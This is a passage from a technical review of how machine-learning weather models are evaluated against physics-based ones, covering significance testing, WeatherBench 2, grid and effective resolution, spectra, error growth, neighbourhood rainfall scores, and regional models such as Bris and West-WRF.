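independent ones. ECMWF's *Scorecard* for AIFS Single v2 covers 180 start times in three months. With a correlation of 0.5, these would be worth about 60. If the average difference were 0.03 °C and the standard deviation 0.2 °C, the difference would be 2.0 standard errors from zero when counting all 180 forecasts as independent, but only 1.2 after the adjustment. An apparently significant result would no longer be one.

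Kocsis and Baran used a block bootstrap. They built 2,000 artificial test periods by drawing runs of consecutive days from the real one, which preserves the persistence of weather from day to day, and recalculated the skill score for each. The spread of these scores gives a confidence interval. The interval can't account for seasons missing from the original data, which covered only 79 days.

Large scorecards also produce false positives. If two models were equally good, about 50 of 1,000 cells would still show a significant difference at the 95% level, and about three would at the 99.7% level. ECMWF's scorecards let the reader switch to the stricter level. Maps of stations have the same problem. Kocsis and Baran tested each station for a lead in either direction at the 5% level, so roughly 10% of stations should show a significant difference by chance. After EMOS, 16% of stations showed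 one at day 10, split almost evenly between the two models, which is close to a tie.

### WeatherBench 2

WeatherBench 2 is a public benchmark that Google researchers built with ECMWF. It provides data, scoring code and a website of results, so that developers don't each choose their own test. The original version uses all forecasts starting at 00:00 and 12:00 UTC in 2020, and its main conventions affect how to read the scores:

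| Convention | Effect on the comparison |
|---|---|
| Test year 2020 | The IFS is an old version, with its ensemble on a 0.2° grid |
| Starts at 00:00 and 12:00 | Models that start from ERA5 get its full nine-hour look-ahead |
| ERA5 is the truth for models trained on it, HRES-fc0 for the IFS | No model gets a penalty for its own starting data, but the references differ |
| Scores on a 1.5° grid, weighted by area | Coarse models are not penalised for missing detail |
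| Less weight where a pressure level lies below ground | Invented values inside mountains don't count |
| ERA5 precipitation as the truth for every model | Rainfall scores are unreliable |

Google Research advises against using analysis data to judge precipitation forecasts, because neither ERA5 nor the operational analysis assimilates precipitation directly. The rainfall values in both datasets largely come from the underlying model.

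The website marks some entries "oper.", meaning they start from operational data. These are closer to a real forecasting test than the ERA5 versions. Developers fine-tuned the operational version of GraphCast but not the one of Pangu-Weather, so the two differ in training as well as design.

In the 2023 results, the leading single-forecast learned models generally had lower RMSE than HRES. They also beat the mean of the IFS ensemble for the first three to six days, after which the ensemble mean was more accurate. The relative scores for 2018 were similar, so the choice of year probably had little effect on these averages. The choice would matter much more for rare events, because one year gives few cases. Whether a day counts as a record can also depend on which reference is used.

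### A checklist for a fair comparison

- Start both models from the same analysis, and name its version and theirs.
- Test on dates after all training and fine-tuning data, preferably for at least a year.
- Score against both analyses and measurements, and report the results separately.
- For stations, give the number in each region and the elevation correction.
- Use the same grid and the same number of ensemble members, or the fair CRPS.
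- Compare forecasts that users could have had at the same hour.
- If users will correct the forecasts, correct both before scoring them.
- Test the differences on matching dates, allowing for persistence and the number of tests.

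## Measuring resolution: grid spacing and the detail a forecast contains

Scores on a common 1.5° grid measure little of a forecast's fine detail. To compare detail, evaluators need to separate four properties that are often all called "resolution". The first is grid spacing, the distance between neighbouring grid points. The second is effective resolution, the smallest scale at which a forecast has realistic variability, which is usually much coarser than the grid spacing. The other two are the number of vertical levels and the time step.

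### Current grids

When AIFS ENS became operational in July 2025, its grid spacing was 31 km, compared with 9 km for the IFS ensemble (ECMWF, 2025). The number of grid columns is inversely proportional to the square of the spacing, so AIFS ENS had about one-twelfth as many. ECMWF and Chevallier and colleagues report that the joint upgrade of May 2026 changed neither grid.

A grid cannot represent a wave shorter than two grid spacings, because it needs at least one point for the crest and one for the trough. The table gives this limit for the main global models, with spacings in degrees converted to distances at the equator:

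| Model | Grid spacing | Shortest possible wave |
|---|---|---|
| IFS, Destination Earth runs | 4.4 km | 9 km |
| IFS, single forecast and ensemble | 9 km | 18 km |
| Aurora, finest version | 0.1° (11 km) | 22 km |
| AIFS Single and AIFS ENS | 31 km | 62 km |
| GraphCast, Pangu-Weather, GenCast, FourCastNet 3 | 0.25° (28 km) | 56 km |
| NeuralGCM, single forecast | 0.7° (78 km) | 156 km |
| NeuralGCM, ensemble | 1.4° (156 km) | 311 km |

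NeuralGCM, from Google, is a hybrid model that solves the equations of motion for the large-scale flow and uses a neural network for processes too small for its grid. Destination Earth, a European Union programme, runs the IFS on a finer grid than ECMWF uses for its regular forecasts. Haiden and Chevallier report that its 4.4 km runs score higher than the operational IFS. *IFS*, a data description from the German Climate Computing Centre (DKRZ), lists 6.6 million columns for the 9 km grid and 26.3 million for a grid of about 4 km.

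The models' grids differ even more vertically. The IFS has 137 levels and AIFS ENS has 14. Combined with its finer horizontal grid, this gives the IFS more than 100 times as many grid cells. Only three of AIFS ENS's levels, at 1000, 925 and 850 hPa, usually lie in the lowest 1.5 km of the atmosphere. A layer of cold air a few hundred metres deep can therefore fall between two levels, although AIFS ENS also forecasts the temperature near the ground separately.

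A forecast with a long time step can miss peaks. Suppose the temperature varies smoothly over the day, from 6 °C below its daily average to 6 °C above it, and the forecast gives values every six hours. If the nearest value is three hours from the peak, the highest forecast temperature is 1.8 °C below the true maximum, even if every value is correct. With hourly values, the shortfall is at most about 0.05 °C.

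### Why learned models stay coarse

The main reason is the training data. ERA5 has a grid spacing of about 31 km and goes back decades, while ECMWF's 9 km analyses cover only a few years. *Improving AIFS Forecast Skill through Fine-Tuning across Spatial Resolutions and Datasets* (Moldovan, Prieto Nemesio and colleagues, 2026) describes a way around this by training AIFS on ERA5 first and then fine-tuning it on six years of 9 km analyses. Early results show stable training and significantly better surface forecasts, so the short archive may not be a lasting obstacle. As of February 2026, ECMWF expected to start producing ERA5's successor, ERA6, soon.

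Memory and computing are the other constraints. The 0.25° version of GraphCast that Subich and colleagues used takes in about 170 million values and puts out 86 million at each step. A 0.1° grid has 6.25 times as many points, so the model would put out about 540 million values per step. Training on longer forecasts takes still more computing. When Subich and colleagues fine-tuned GraphCast, each batch of 12-step forecasts took about 19 times as much processor time as a batch of single steps.

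Developers save computing by using a coarser grid inside the network. AIFS Single reads and writes data on its 31 km grid, but does most of its calculations on about 40,000 points spaced roughly 1° apart. The output can still contain detail finer than 1° because each internal point can hold many numbers describing its surroundings, but the coarser grid makes fine detail harder to preserve.

### Reading a power spectrum

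A power spectrum shows how much of a map's variability comes from features of each size. The calculation splits the map into waves and adds the squared amplitudes of those with the same wavenumber n. The wavelength is about 40,000/n km, so wavenumber 10 corresponds to weather systems 4,000 km across and wavenumber 100 to features of 400 km.

The energy in real wind spectra falls steeply as wavelength decreases. Down to wavelengths of about 400 km, it is roughly proportional to n⁻³, where n is the wavenumber, so halving the wavelength cuts the energy by a factor of eight. At shorter wavelengths it falls more slowly, roughly as n⁻⁵ᐟ³. Small features therefore contribute little to the total variability, and a forecast can lose many of them without much change in its overall activity. This helps explain how Pangu-Weather could have activity similar to the IFS's in ECMWF's early test and still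 lack fine detail.

*(Sparse) Attention to the Details* (2026) defines effective resolution as the wavelength at which a model's spectrum starts to depart from the true one. In practice, evaluators choose a threshold. Subich and colleagues use the point where the forecast has lost 25% of the energy. For example, suppose a five-day forecast and the analysis have these spectra:

| Wavenumber | Wavelength | Energy in analysis | Energy in forecast | Ratio |
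|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 2,000 km | 1,000 | 980 | 0.98 |
| 40 | 1,000 km | 125 | 110 | 0.88 |
| 80 | 500 km | 15.6 | 10.9 | 0.70 |
| 160 | 250 km | 1.95 | 0.60 | 0.31 |

The ratio falls to 0.75 at a wavelength of about 600 km, so the effective resolution is about 600 km. With a threshold of 0.5, it would be about 350 km. A figure for effective resolution is therefore hard to interpret without its threshold, variable and lead time.

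At wavelengths below about 200 km, the IFS has more energy than ERA5 because its grid is finer. An evaluator who treats ERA5 as the truth can therefore mistake realistic detail in the IFS for an error.

Random noise also adds variability at small scales, so more energy is not always better. *PhysMetrics.Weather* (2026) compared the models' wind spectra at 500 hPa with ERA5's. All the models matched fairly well at 12 hours. By days 5 and 10, GraphCast and Pangu-Weather had lost energy at small scales, while FuXi had too much, possibly because of artificial noise between grid points. The spectra of the IFS and NeuralGCM stayed stable. A spectrum does not show where features are, so evaluators also need the coherence, which is the correlation between forecast and truth at each wavelength.

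Interpolating a forecast to a finer grid adds points but no detail. Suppose two neighbouring grid points are at 10 and 14 °C, and a valley between them is at 6 °C. Linear interpolation gives 12 °C halfway between the points, and any other points added between them also get values between 10 and 14 °C, so the cold valley is still missing. On a spectrum, the energy of an interpolated forecast drops sharply at wavelengths too short for the original grid to represent. AIFS products, for example, come on a 0.25° grid whose points at 60° north are only 14 km apart from east to west, but the model's own grid spacing there is still about 31 km.

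### Bonavita's tests of Pangu-Weather

*On some limitations of current data-driven weather forecasting models* (Bonavita, 2023; journal version 2024) was the first detailed study of these effects. Bonavita compared Pangu-Weather's spectra with those of ERA5 and the IFS. The IFS's spectra barely changed with lead time, but Pangu-Weather's had too little energy at wavelengths below about 500–700 km, even though its grid spacing is 0.25°. Pangu-Weather's forecasts lost most of this energy in the first 24 hours.

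Pangu-Weather's spectra did not match those of the IFS ensemble mean, so approximating the average of the possible outcomes may not fully explain its loss of fine detail. At 12–24 hours the ensemble mean still had nearly all of ERA5's energy, while Pangu-Weather had already lost much of its fine detail. At day 5 the ensemble mean was smoother than Pangu-Weather at the scale of large weather systems.

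*On the effective resolution of AI weather prediction models* (2026) offers an explanation for the day 5 result. It finds that an ideal learned model approximately follows the forecast mean only for the lead times used in its training. Pangu-Weather was trained on single steps of up to 24 hours, so its training did not reward smoothing features that become unpredictable only after several days. The early loss of detail must have additional causes, such as the network's limited capacity.

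Bonavita also tested whether the forecasts were physically consistent. Away from the equator and the ground, large-scale wind blows nearly parallel to lines of equal geopotential, at a speed close to

V = |∇Φ| / f

where ∇Φ is the horizontal gradient of geopotential and f measures the effect of the Earth's rotation at that latitude. At 45° north, a difference of 60 m in the height of a pressure surface over 500 km gives a wind of about 11 m/s. Meteorologists call this the geostrophic wind. The difference between it and the actual wind, the ageostrophic wind, is usually small, but it is closely linked to rising air and rain.

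In Pangu-Weather's forecasts, the geostrophic and ageostrophic parts of the wind were both too weak, and the ageostrophic part weakened more. The ratio of ageostrophic to geostrophic wind was already too low at short lead times and fell further as the forecast went on. The flow also had too little divergence (the spreading out of air) relative to its rotation. In the IFS's forecasts, both ratios stayed close to ERA5's.

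Weak divergence implies weak vertical motion, because air that converges has to go up or down. Pangu-Weather does not forecast vertical motion, so Bonavita calculated it from the horizontal winds. Over the sea, the vertical motion was about 40% weaker than in physics-based forecasts run at ERA5's resolution, and about 50% weaker than in the IFS. A forecaster who used Pangu-Weather's winds to find rising air would therefore underestimate how strongly it rises.

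These balance tests used only a few days in September 2023 and one early model, Pangu-Weather, which was trained on absolute error. Later models differ in relevant ways; AIFS ENS, for example, forecasts vertical motion directly and is trained on a probabilistic score. Bonavita's figures are therefore good evidence about Pangu-Weather but not about current ensembles.

### Comparing learned models with coarser physics-based ones

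Selz and Craig (2026), in *Can AI-Based Weather Prediction Models Simulate the Butterfly Effect?*, measured smoothness more intuitively by comparing six learned models with ICON, the German weather service's physics-based model, run at four grid spacings. They compared the models' wind spectra at 300 hPa. ICON with a 20 km grid had far more energy at small scales than the learned models, most of which have a grid spacing of 0.25°. ICON was still much sharper at 40 km. Most of the learned models were about as smooth as ICON at 80 km.

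FourCastNet version 2 (the SFNO model) was the smoothest, with too little energy even at 2,000 km. Most of the others fell below the IFS's energy at scales between 1,000 and 500 km, whereas GenCast maintained its energy at scales as small as about 300 km. The spectra cover days 2 to 3 of forecasts from a single start date, so the ranking of the models is less certain than their general shortfall in energy relative to the IFS.

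Smoothness of this kind improves squared-error scores by reducing the double penalty. In their work on effective resolution, Selz, Bruinsma and colleagues suggest rescaling the spectra of two forecasts before comparing them. An evaluator could, for example, reduce the amplitude of the IFS's waves at each wavelength to match the learned model's, then compare RMSE. If the learned model's lead disappears, its advantage came from smoothing. Unlike recalibration at each grid point, this method directly accounts for how the difference in smoothness varies with scale.

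### A loss function that keeps fine detail

Subich and colleagues changed the training itself. At each wavelength, let a be the strength of the waves in the forecast, b their strength in the truth and c the coherence. The squared error is then

(a − b)² + 2ab(1 − c)

The first term penalises waves of the wrong strength and the second penalises waves in the wrong place. But the second term also shrinks when the forecast weakens its waves, so a network can lower its error by smoothing. The modified loss is

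(a − b)² + 2 max(a², b²)(1 − c)

The larger of a² and b² can never be less than b², so weakening the waves no longer reduces the penalty for misplacing them. For true waves of strength 1 and a coherence of 0.6, the two losses are:

| Strength of forecast waves | Squared error | Modified loss |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.64 | 0.96 |
| 1.0 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| 1.2 | 1.00 | 1.19 |

The damped forecast has the lowest squared error, whereas the modified loss is lowest when features have the correct strength. The modified loss has no parameters to tune, and a network can still reduce it by placing features more accurately.

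Subich and colleagues fine-tuned GraphCast with this loss on data from 2016–2021 and tested it on 2022. The fine-tuning took about 26 days on one graphics processor, compared with roughly a year to train a similar model from scratch. They report that the effective resolution improved from 1,250 km to 160 km.

These two figures use different criteria. At 1,250 km, the original GraphCast's five-day forecasts had lost 25% of their energy. The new version had no clear cut-off of this kind, so Subich and colleagues used the scale at which longer forecasts began to have too much energy. The improvement is large, but the ratio of the two figures is not a precise measure of it.

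Subich and colleagues tested whether their forecasts were sharper only because of added random noise. They built ensembles from successive forecasts, using the method of Brenowitz and colleagues. The new version had a consistently better CRPS, with little change in the RMSE of the ensemble mean. This suggests that the added detail made the spread more realistic without harming the large-scale forecast. The new version also predicted stronger tropical cyclones.

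### Spectra of ensemble members

Ensemble training also preserves detail, but a forecast with a realistic amount of energy can still behave unrealistically. Chen, Oskarsson and colleagues (2026), in *Butterfly Effect and the Kinetic Energy Cascade*, compared four 50-member learned ensembles with the IFS ensemble, using winds at 500 hPa. AIFS ENS, GenCast and FourCastNet 3 had realistic energy spectra, but NeuralGCM had too little energy at wavelengths shorter than about 570 km (beyond wavenumber 70). Its coarse grid and its training, which ignored the spectrum beyond wavenumber 80, may both have contributed.

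Chen and colleagues then measured how the energy at each scale changed over 108 hours. In the IFS ensemble, energy fell at small scales and rose at the largest scales, as they expected, because energy in the atmosphere transfers to larger scales. NeuralGCM behaved most like the IFS ensemble. In AIFS ENS and GenCast, energy built up at small scales, and in FourCastNet 3 it stayed roughly constant.

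A possible cause is the random noise that creates the members. AIFS ENS and GenCast use noise that is independent from point to point, while FourCastNet 3 and NeuralGCM use noise that varies smoothly across the globe. But the models differ in many other ways, and the change in energy is only an indirect sign of transfer between scales. The test also used only one start date and a common 1° grid, which cannot represent anything shorter than about 220 km. The test therefore cannot establish how well AIFS ENS represents detail near its grid scale.

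### The growth of tiny errors

In physics-based models, very small errors grow much faster than large ones. The small errors grow first in thunderstorms and other areas of heavy rain, where they can completely change the pattern of clouds within 6–12 hours. They then spread through waves in the air and gradually affect larger weather systems. After about two weeks, even the largest patterns are unpredictable. Meteorologists often call this the butterfly effect. It limits how far ahead anyone could forecast, even with almost perfect starting data.

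Selz and Craig tested whether learned models reproduce it. They started five-member ensembles from 26 June 2021, with differences between members only 0.1% as large as those in ECMWF's assimilation ensemble. They measured the growth with the difference kinetic energy,

DKE = var(u) + var(v)

where u and v are the eastward and northward winds and the variance is taken across the members. Reducing the starting differences by a factor of 1,000 cuts the DKE by a factor of a million. In ICON at 2.5 km, it grew about 100,000-fold in the first 12 hours.

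Pangu-Weather and Aurora showed no such burst; their errors grew slowly from the start or shrank slightly. GraphCast, GenCast, FourCastNet and NeuralGCM showed faster early growth, but Selz and Craig traced it to numerical noise, which was spread fairly evenly over the map instead of clustering in areas of rain. In FourCastNet and NeuralGCM, the fast growth vanished when the same model ran on an ordinary processor instead of a graphics processor, which would not happen if a real physical process caused it.

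This failure has little effect on the spread of today's forecasts. From about day 2, errors in all the models grew at similar rates, with the DKE doubling roughly once a day. Earlier work that Selz and Craig cite suggests that the butterfly effect would dominate only if starting errors fell to about 10% of their present size. But the failure makes learned models unreliable for estimating how far much better observations could improve forecasts, because the models can make the atmosphere look more predictable than it is.

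### Does coarse training data make forecasts better?

Hassanzadeh, Li and colleagues (2026) argue in *Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past* that learned models' accuracy and their missing error growth have the same cause. Training data with coarse grids and long time steps leave out the small, fast processes where errors grow quickest. A network can still learn the average effect of these processes on large weather systems without reproducing the rapid error growth.

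Their clearest evidence comes from Lorenz 96, a simple set of equations with 8 slow variables, which stand for large-scale weather, and 256 fast ones. They trained networks with the same design and squared-error loss on different parts of the data. Networks trained only on the slow variables at long intervals forecast those variables well but had no butterfly effect. When the training data included all the variables at every time step, the networks had rapid error growth like that of the real equations, and their forecast errors were about seven times larger. Since the loss was the same, squared-error training alone cannot explain the missing butterfly effect.

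Hassanzadeh and colleagues found a similar trade-off in Pangu-Weather, which has separate networks for steps of 24, 6, 3 and 1 hours. When they ran each network continuously, the 24-hour one stayed skilful for 9.3 days, measured as the time until the anomaly correlation fell to 0.6, while the 1-hour one stayed skilful for only 2.0 days. Small errors also grew much faster in the 1-hour network.

The Pangu-Weather result has another possible explanation. The 1-hour network must run 24 times to forecast one day, so its own errors can build up over many more steps. It also produced small-scale variability that ERA5 barely contains, and its early errors did not always grow where it was raining. All four networks use the same 0.25° grid, so comparing them does not directly test the effect of a coarser grid. The hypothesis is plausible, but its strongest support still comes from a system far simpler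 than the atmosphere.

### What a coarse grid can and cannot forecast

Learned models can forecast large-scale patterns well on a coarse grid. AIFS beats the IFS on most medium-range scores, although its grid spacing is more than three times as large. Alexe and colleagues report that a 1° diffusion version of AIFS was competitive with the 9 km IFS ensemble in upper-air scores. A weather system 4,000 km across spans about 130 points on a 31 km grid, enough to represent its shape easily.

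In physics-based models, a finer grid usually improves the forecast. When ECMWF refined the IFS ensemble's grid from 18 to 9 km in 2023, upper-air scores improved. *IFS upgrade brings many improvements and unifies medium-range resolutions* (Lang, Schepers and Rodwell, 2023) highlights particular gains for temperature near the ground, wind and tropical cyclones. Other changes in the same upgrade contributed to these improvements. The early 9 km tests of AIFS also suggest better surface forecasts, so learned models can probably benefit from finer grids where local detail matters.

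Fronts and the cores of tropical cyclones can be as little as 50–80 km across. A 31 km grid has only two or three points across such a feature, compared with six to nine on a 9 km grid, and smoothing can weaken the feature further. Even a perfect forecast loses some detail on a coarse grid. If 60 mm of rain falls on one 9 km cell and none on the 11 cells around it, the average over a 31 km cell is 5 mm. A coarse model that forecasts 5 mm is right for its grid cell, but its forecast doesn't show that part of the cell will get 60 mm.

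## Local rain and wind: fine-grid models and hybrids

Mountains, coastlines and thunderstorms can change the weather within a few kilometres, far less than the width of a grid cell in most global learned models. A fair test in such places needs a fine-grid physics-based model for comparison and a score that gives credit for predicting a shower slightly out of place. Many published comparisons lack one or both.

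### Neighbourhood verification

Suppose 30 mm of rain falls in the centre cell of a 7 × 7 grid and none falls elsewhere. One forecast puts 30 mm in the next cell to the east. Another puts 10 mm each in the centre cell and the cells on either side. The sum of squared errors is 1,800 for the first forecast and 600 for the second, even though only the first predicts a downpour.

Neighbourhood verification avoids this double penalty by comparing the forecast and the observations over an area around each point. The best-known score of this type is the fractions skill score (FSS):

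1. Choose a threshold, such as 20 mm, and mark every cell that reaches it, once for the forecast and once for the observations.
2. Centre a window on each cell in turn, and work out what fraction of the window's cells are marked. Call this F for the forecast and O for the observations.
3. Combine the fractions from all the windows:

FSS = 1 − Σ(F − O)² / (ΣF² + ΣO²)

A perfect forecast scores 1. In the example, nine 3 × 3 windows contain the observed downpour and nine contain the forecast one. Each downpour fills 1/9 of any window that contains it. Six windows contain both downpours and six contain only one, so the FSS is 1 − (6/81)/(18/81), or about 0.67.

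| Window | 30 mm, one cell too far east | 10 mm in each of three cells |
|---|---|---|
| 1 × 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 × 3 | 0.67 | 0 |
| 5 × 5 | 0.80 | 0 |

The blurred forecast never reaches 20 mm, so it scores zero with every window. Some evaluators set the threshold at a percentile of each model's own rainfall, which removes the penalty for forecasting too little rain.

The FSS penalizes location errors less as the window grows. When the window covers the whole region, only the total marked area matters, so a forecast with twice as many marked cells as the observations scores 0.8 wherever those cells are. Evaluators should therefore show the FSS for a range of windows and thresholds.

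The choice of score can change the result. Messori and colleagues cite a study of instability and wind shear, two ingredients of severe thunderstorms, in which GraphCast and Pangu-Weather matched or beat HRES on RMSE but did not consistently beat it on the FSS.

### GraphCast against a 3 km model for extreme rain

*Evaluating extreme precipitation forecasts* (Loveday and Hertneky, 2025) compared GraphCast with the High-Resolution Rapid Refresh (HRRR), a US physics-based model. HRRR's 3 km grid is fine enough to simulate thunderstorms directly, which makes it a much harder benchmark for local rain than a global model. GraphCast ran on its usual 0.25° grid, starting from the analysis of NOAA's global model, the GFS.

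The test covered 973 forecasts, one from 00:00 UTC almost every day between January 2022 and August 2024. It started in 2022 because GraphCast's fine-tuning data ended in 2021. Loveday and Hertneky scored forecasts of six-hour rainfall up to 48 hours ahead, the limit of HRRR's forecasts, against measurements from automatic weather stations across the contiguous United States. They gave less weight to stations in dense clusters so that well-observed regions did not dominate the scores.

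They defined extreme rain by the 99th and 99.9th percentiles of six-hour rainfall at each location. They took these thresholds from ERA5 data for 1990–2020 because many stations lacked long records. A year has about 1,460 six-hour periods, so rainfall at a location should exceed the lower threshold about 15 times a year and the higher one about 1.5 times. The lower threshold therefore includes heavy rain that recurs often as well as rare disasters.

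Loveday and Hertneky treated the neighbourhood of forecast cells around each rain gauge as an ensemble. If two of nine cells have more than 30 mm, for example, the forecast chance of more than 30 mm at the gauge is 22%. They chose neighbourhoods that covered about the same area in both models. One GraphCast cell corresponds to 7 × 9 HRRR cells (about 21 × 27 km), and 3 × 3 GraphCast cells to 21 × 27 HRRR cells (about 63 × 81 km). They scored the resulting distributions with the CRPS and, for extreme rain, with a threshold-weighted version that counts only errors above the threshold.

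| Rain scored | Area compared | Better model |
|---|---|---|
| All amounts | Single cell from each model | HRRR for the first 24 hours, then mixed |
| All amounts | Matching neighbourhoods | HRRR at every lead time |
| Above the 99th percentile | Single cell from each model | GraphCast at every lead time |
| Above the 99th percentile | Matching neighbourhoods | HRRR at short lead times only |
| Above the 99.9th percentile | Matching neighbourhoods | HRRR significantly better only at 6 hours, with the larger neighbourhood |

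GraphCast's lead for extreme rain at single grid cells therefore came partly from the double penalty, since HRRR overtook it at short lead times once the scoring gave credit for near misses. Loveday and Hertneky suggest that HRRR's early advantage may come from radar data in its starting analysis. By the second day, the 3 km grid brought no clear benefit for extremes.

GraphCast also forecast heavy rain much less often than the gauges recorded it, whereas HRRR closely matched the observed frequencies. Averaging HRRR's forecasts over blocks of 7 × 9 grid cells made heavy rain less frequent, but still much more frequent than in GraphCast's forecasts. GraphCast's coarse grid therefore explains only part of the shortfall, and the smoothing in its forecasts probably explains much of the rest.

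A forecaster who knows that GraphCast's rainfall amounts are too low could adjust them, so Loveday and Hertneky recalibrated both models and scored them again. For extreme rain, HRRR was still better at 6 hours in both matching neighbourhoods. GraphCast was slightly better in the larger neighbourhood from 24 hours onwards, but the difference was not statistically significant.

The neighbourhood method itself probably favours HRRR, because the larger neighbourhood contains 567 HRRR values but only nine GraphCast values, and the ordinary CRPS penalises small ensembles. If the values were independent, the penalty would be about 11% for GraphCast and 0.2% for HRRR. Neighbouring cells are far from independent, so the true effect is hard to estimate. Loveday and Hertneky accept this bias because they aimed to score the neighbourhood forecasts as a meteorologist would use them.

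### Californian wind and the Henan rainfall

The choice of baseline can change how accurate learned models appear. Messori and colleagues tested wind forecasts for California against station measurements taken ten metres above the ground. They report that the learned models were about as accurate as the global models GFS and HRES, but all were clearly less accurate than West-WRF, a regional physics-based model.

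The Center for Western Weather and Water Extremes (CW3E) in San Diego developed West-WRF by adapting the widely used Weather Research and Forecasting model (WRF) to the region. CW3E's *West-WRF Integrated Water Vapor (IWV) Forecasts* shows a 9 km grid over the northeast Pacific, a 3 km grid along the US West Coast and a 1 km grid around San Francisco Bay. Finer grids can represent more of the valleys and ridges that steer the wind, although West-WRF's regional tuning may also have helped.

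In July 2021, rainfall in Henan, China, broke the national record for a single hour. According to Messori and colleagues, two coarse learned models, GraphCast and FuXi, both forecast the large-scale causes, including a strong subtropical high, Typhoon In-Fa and the moisture flowing into the region. GraphCast placed the rain more accurately than HRES and, when started a few days ahead, also forecast its timing better. But HRES forecast the amount more accurately, and GraphCast's total was too low even when the forecast started as the event began.

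HRES also has too coarse a grid, at about 9 km, to simulate individual thunderstorms, so the Henan study cannot show whether GraphCast would have placed the rain better than a kilometre-scale model. The study does suggest combining a learned model's large-scale forecast with a finer source of local detail, and developers have tried three main ways to do this.

### Bris, a learned model with a stretched grid

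The most direct way to forecast local rain and wind with machine learning is to train a model on fine-grid data for one region. A limited-area model covers only that region and takes the weather at its edges from a separate global forecast. A stretched-grid model covers the whole globe but has a finer grid over the region, so weather systems can enter the region without crossing a boundary between two models. *A comparison of stretched-grid and limited-area modelling* (2025), from the Dutch weather service, found the two designs about equally accurate when they shared nearly the same network and training.

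Nipen, Haugen and colleagues (2024), in *Regional data-driven weather modeling with a global stretched-grid*, describe Bris, a Norwegian Meteorological Institute model with a 2.5 km grid over the Nordic countries and a 31 km grid elsewhere. Its network passes information between grid points along a graph, so the points can be arranged in any pattern. Only a few years of 2.5 km analyses were available, and training on those alone gave poor forecasts of large weather systems. The developers therefore trained Bris first on 43 years of ERA5, then on 3.3 years of the fine analyses. In the second stage they gave the Nordic region 33% of the weight in the loss, although it covers only 1.2% of the Earth's surface.

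The fine analyses came from MEPS, the physics-based ensemble that Nordic weather services run at 2.5 km. MEPS is also the main baseline, and its grid makes it a fair rival. Nipen and colleagues compared the two at Norwegian weather stations from June 2023 to May 2024:

- For temperature, Bris was about 24 hours ahead of MEPS in RMSE.
- For six-hour rainfall, it had a lower RMSE but forecast too little heavy rain.
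- For wind, its RMSE was similar to that of a single MEPS forecast, but it scored worse for winds above 15 m/s.
- For sea-level pressure, its errors grew faster, and MEPS was more accurate beyond the first day.

Much of the temperature gain probably arises, as with AIFS, because Bris was trained on an analysis that fits station reports closely, whereas the MEPS forecast loses much of that information within six hours. Nipen and colleagues scored both models at the stations that feed the analysis, and don't expect the gains to be as large where there are no stations.

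They also compared Bris with the IFS on a 0.1° grid. Bris scored better for most wind thresholds, largely because the IFS misses strong winds on Norwegian mountains. The result is useful for choosing between these two forecasts, but it is little evidence of how learned and physics-based methods compare in general, since the physics-based MEPS also represents those winds.

### The Bris ensemble

The first Bris was trained on squared error and smoothed its forecasts. Nordhagen, Haugen and colleagues (2025), in *High-Resolution Probabilistic Data-Driven Weather Modeling with a Stretched Grid*, replaced it with an ensemble trained on CRPS. When they applied CRPS only at individual grid points, the members were full of small-scale noise, with too much spectral energy below about 10 km. They fixed most of this by splitting each map into waves and adding the CRPS of the wave coefficients to the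 loss. The loss then depends on the size and position of each member's waves as well as its value at each point.

In an updated test, Nordhagen and colleagues compared 30 Bris members with the 30 MEPS members at 254 Norwegian stations from April 2025 to March 2026. They used the fair CRPS and averaged over lead times up to 60 hours:

| Variable | Average gain over MEPS | Change with lead time |
|---|---|---|
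| Temperature near the ground | 13% | 11–15% throughout |
| Sea-level pressure | 10% | From 3% at 6 hours to 15% at 60 hours |
| Wind ten metres above the ground | 0.8% | Better only after 6 hours |
| Six-hour rainfall | 0.6% | Slightly worse up to 12 hours |

Bris is therefore clearly more accurate than MEPS for temperature and pressure, but the two are almost level for local wind and rain. Bris's small gain for wind comes mostly from weak winds, which are far more common than strong ones. When Nordhagen and colleagues scored forecasts of the chance that wind would exceed particular speeds, Bris was similar to MEPS or slightly worse at every threshold.

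The Bris ensemble also has too little spread. One reason is that all its members start from the same analysis, whereas MEPS members start from different ones. For Storm Dave on 5 April 2026, both systems gave high probabilities of strong gales on Norway's exposed southern coast 48 hours ahead. Bris gave high probabilities over a broader area, which may reflect overconfidence. Both gave low probabilities at some stations where strong gales occurred. The strongest winds fell between Bris's six-hourly forecast times, so a finer grid alone would not have captured the peak.

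ECMWF's learned ensemble, which has a coarser 31 km grid, was less accurate than Bris for wind but more accurate than both Bris and MEPS for sea-level pressure, which depends on large weather systems. So the model that best predicts a storm's position may not be the best for wind at a mountain station.

Bris's largest advantage is its low energy use. Nordhagen and colleagues estimate that one Bris ensemble member uses about 5 Wh, while a MEPS member uses 2.3 kWh, about 460 times as much. The Norwegian institute has run Bris four times a day for internal use since October 2025.

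### Learned models for the western United States

CW3E used the same stretched-grid approach for rain in the western United States. Much of the heaviest rain there comes from atmospheric rivers, narrow bands of moist air that drop their water as they rise over the mountains. In *A regional high resolution AI weather model*, Baño-Medina, Sengupta and colleagues (2025) tested a version with a 6 km regional grid over three winters (2020/21 to 2022/23). They checked its forecasts against PRISM, a 4 km map of daily rainfall based on gauge measurements and adjusted for elevation.

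A learned model with a uniform 31 km grid had the lowest RMSE, and West-WRF, at 9 km, had the highest. The ranking was very different by FSS for precipitation above 20 mm a day, where the 31 km model did poorly and the 6 km model beat both it and the IFS. West-WRF scored higher than the 6 km model only for windows wider than about 280 km at two days ahead, and about 160 km at four days. By day 6, the 6 km model scored higher than West-WRF.

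The 6 km model also closely matched the observed frequency of heavy rain up to the 99th percentile. In forecasts two days ahead, it predicted too little rain above about 150 mm a day, while West-WRF still agreed with PRISM.

The baselines in this study were too coarse to show whether the learned model was better. The IFS forecasts were on a 0.25° grid, although the operational grid is much finer, and West-WRF had larger grid cells than the learned model it was compared with. The learned models also started from reanalysis, while the physics-based ones started from operational analyses, so a better starting state may account for some of the learned models' advantage.

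*West-WRF AI 2-km* (2026) compares a 2 km learned model with stronger baselines, West-WRF at 3 km and the IFS at 9 km. In day-4 rainfall forecasts, the learned model's RMSE was 0.96 mm a day, 4% lower than West-WRF's and 15% lower than the IFS's. Errors for individual days in the earlier study were several millimetres, so this RMSE was probably calculated from maps of average rainfall. If so, the model puts rain on the right slopes over a winter, but the RMSE doesn't measure how well it forecasts a particular storm. The model produced about 18% too many rainy days, while West-WRF produced about 5.5% too few.

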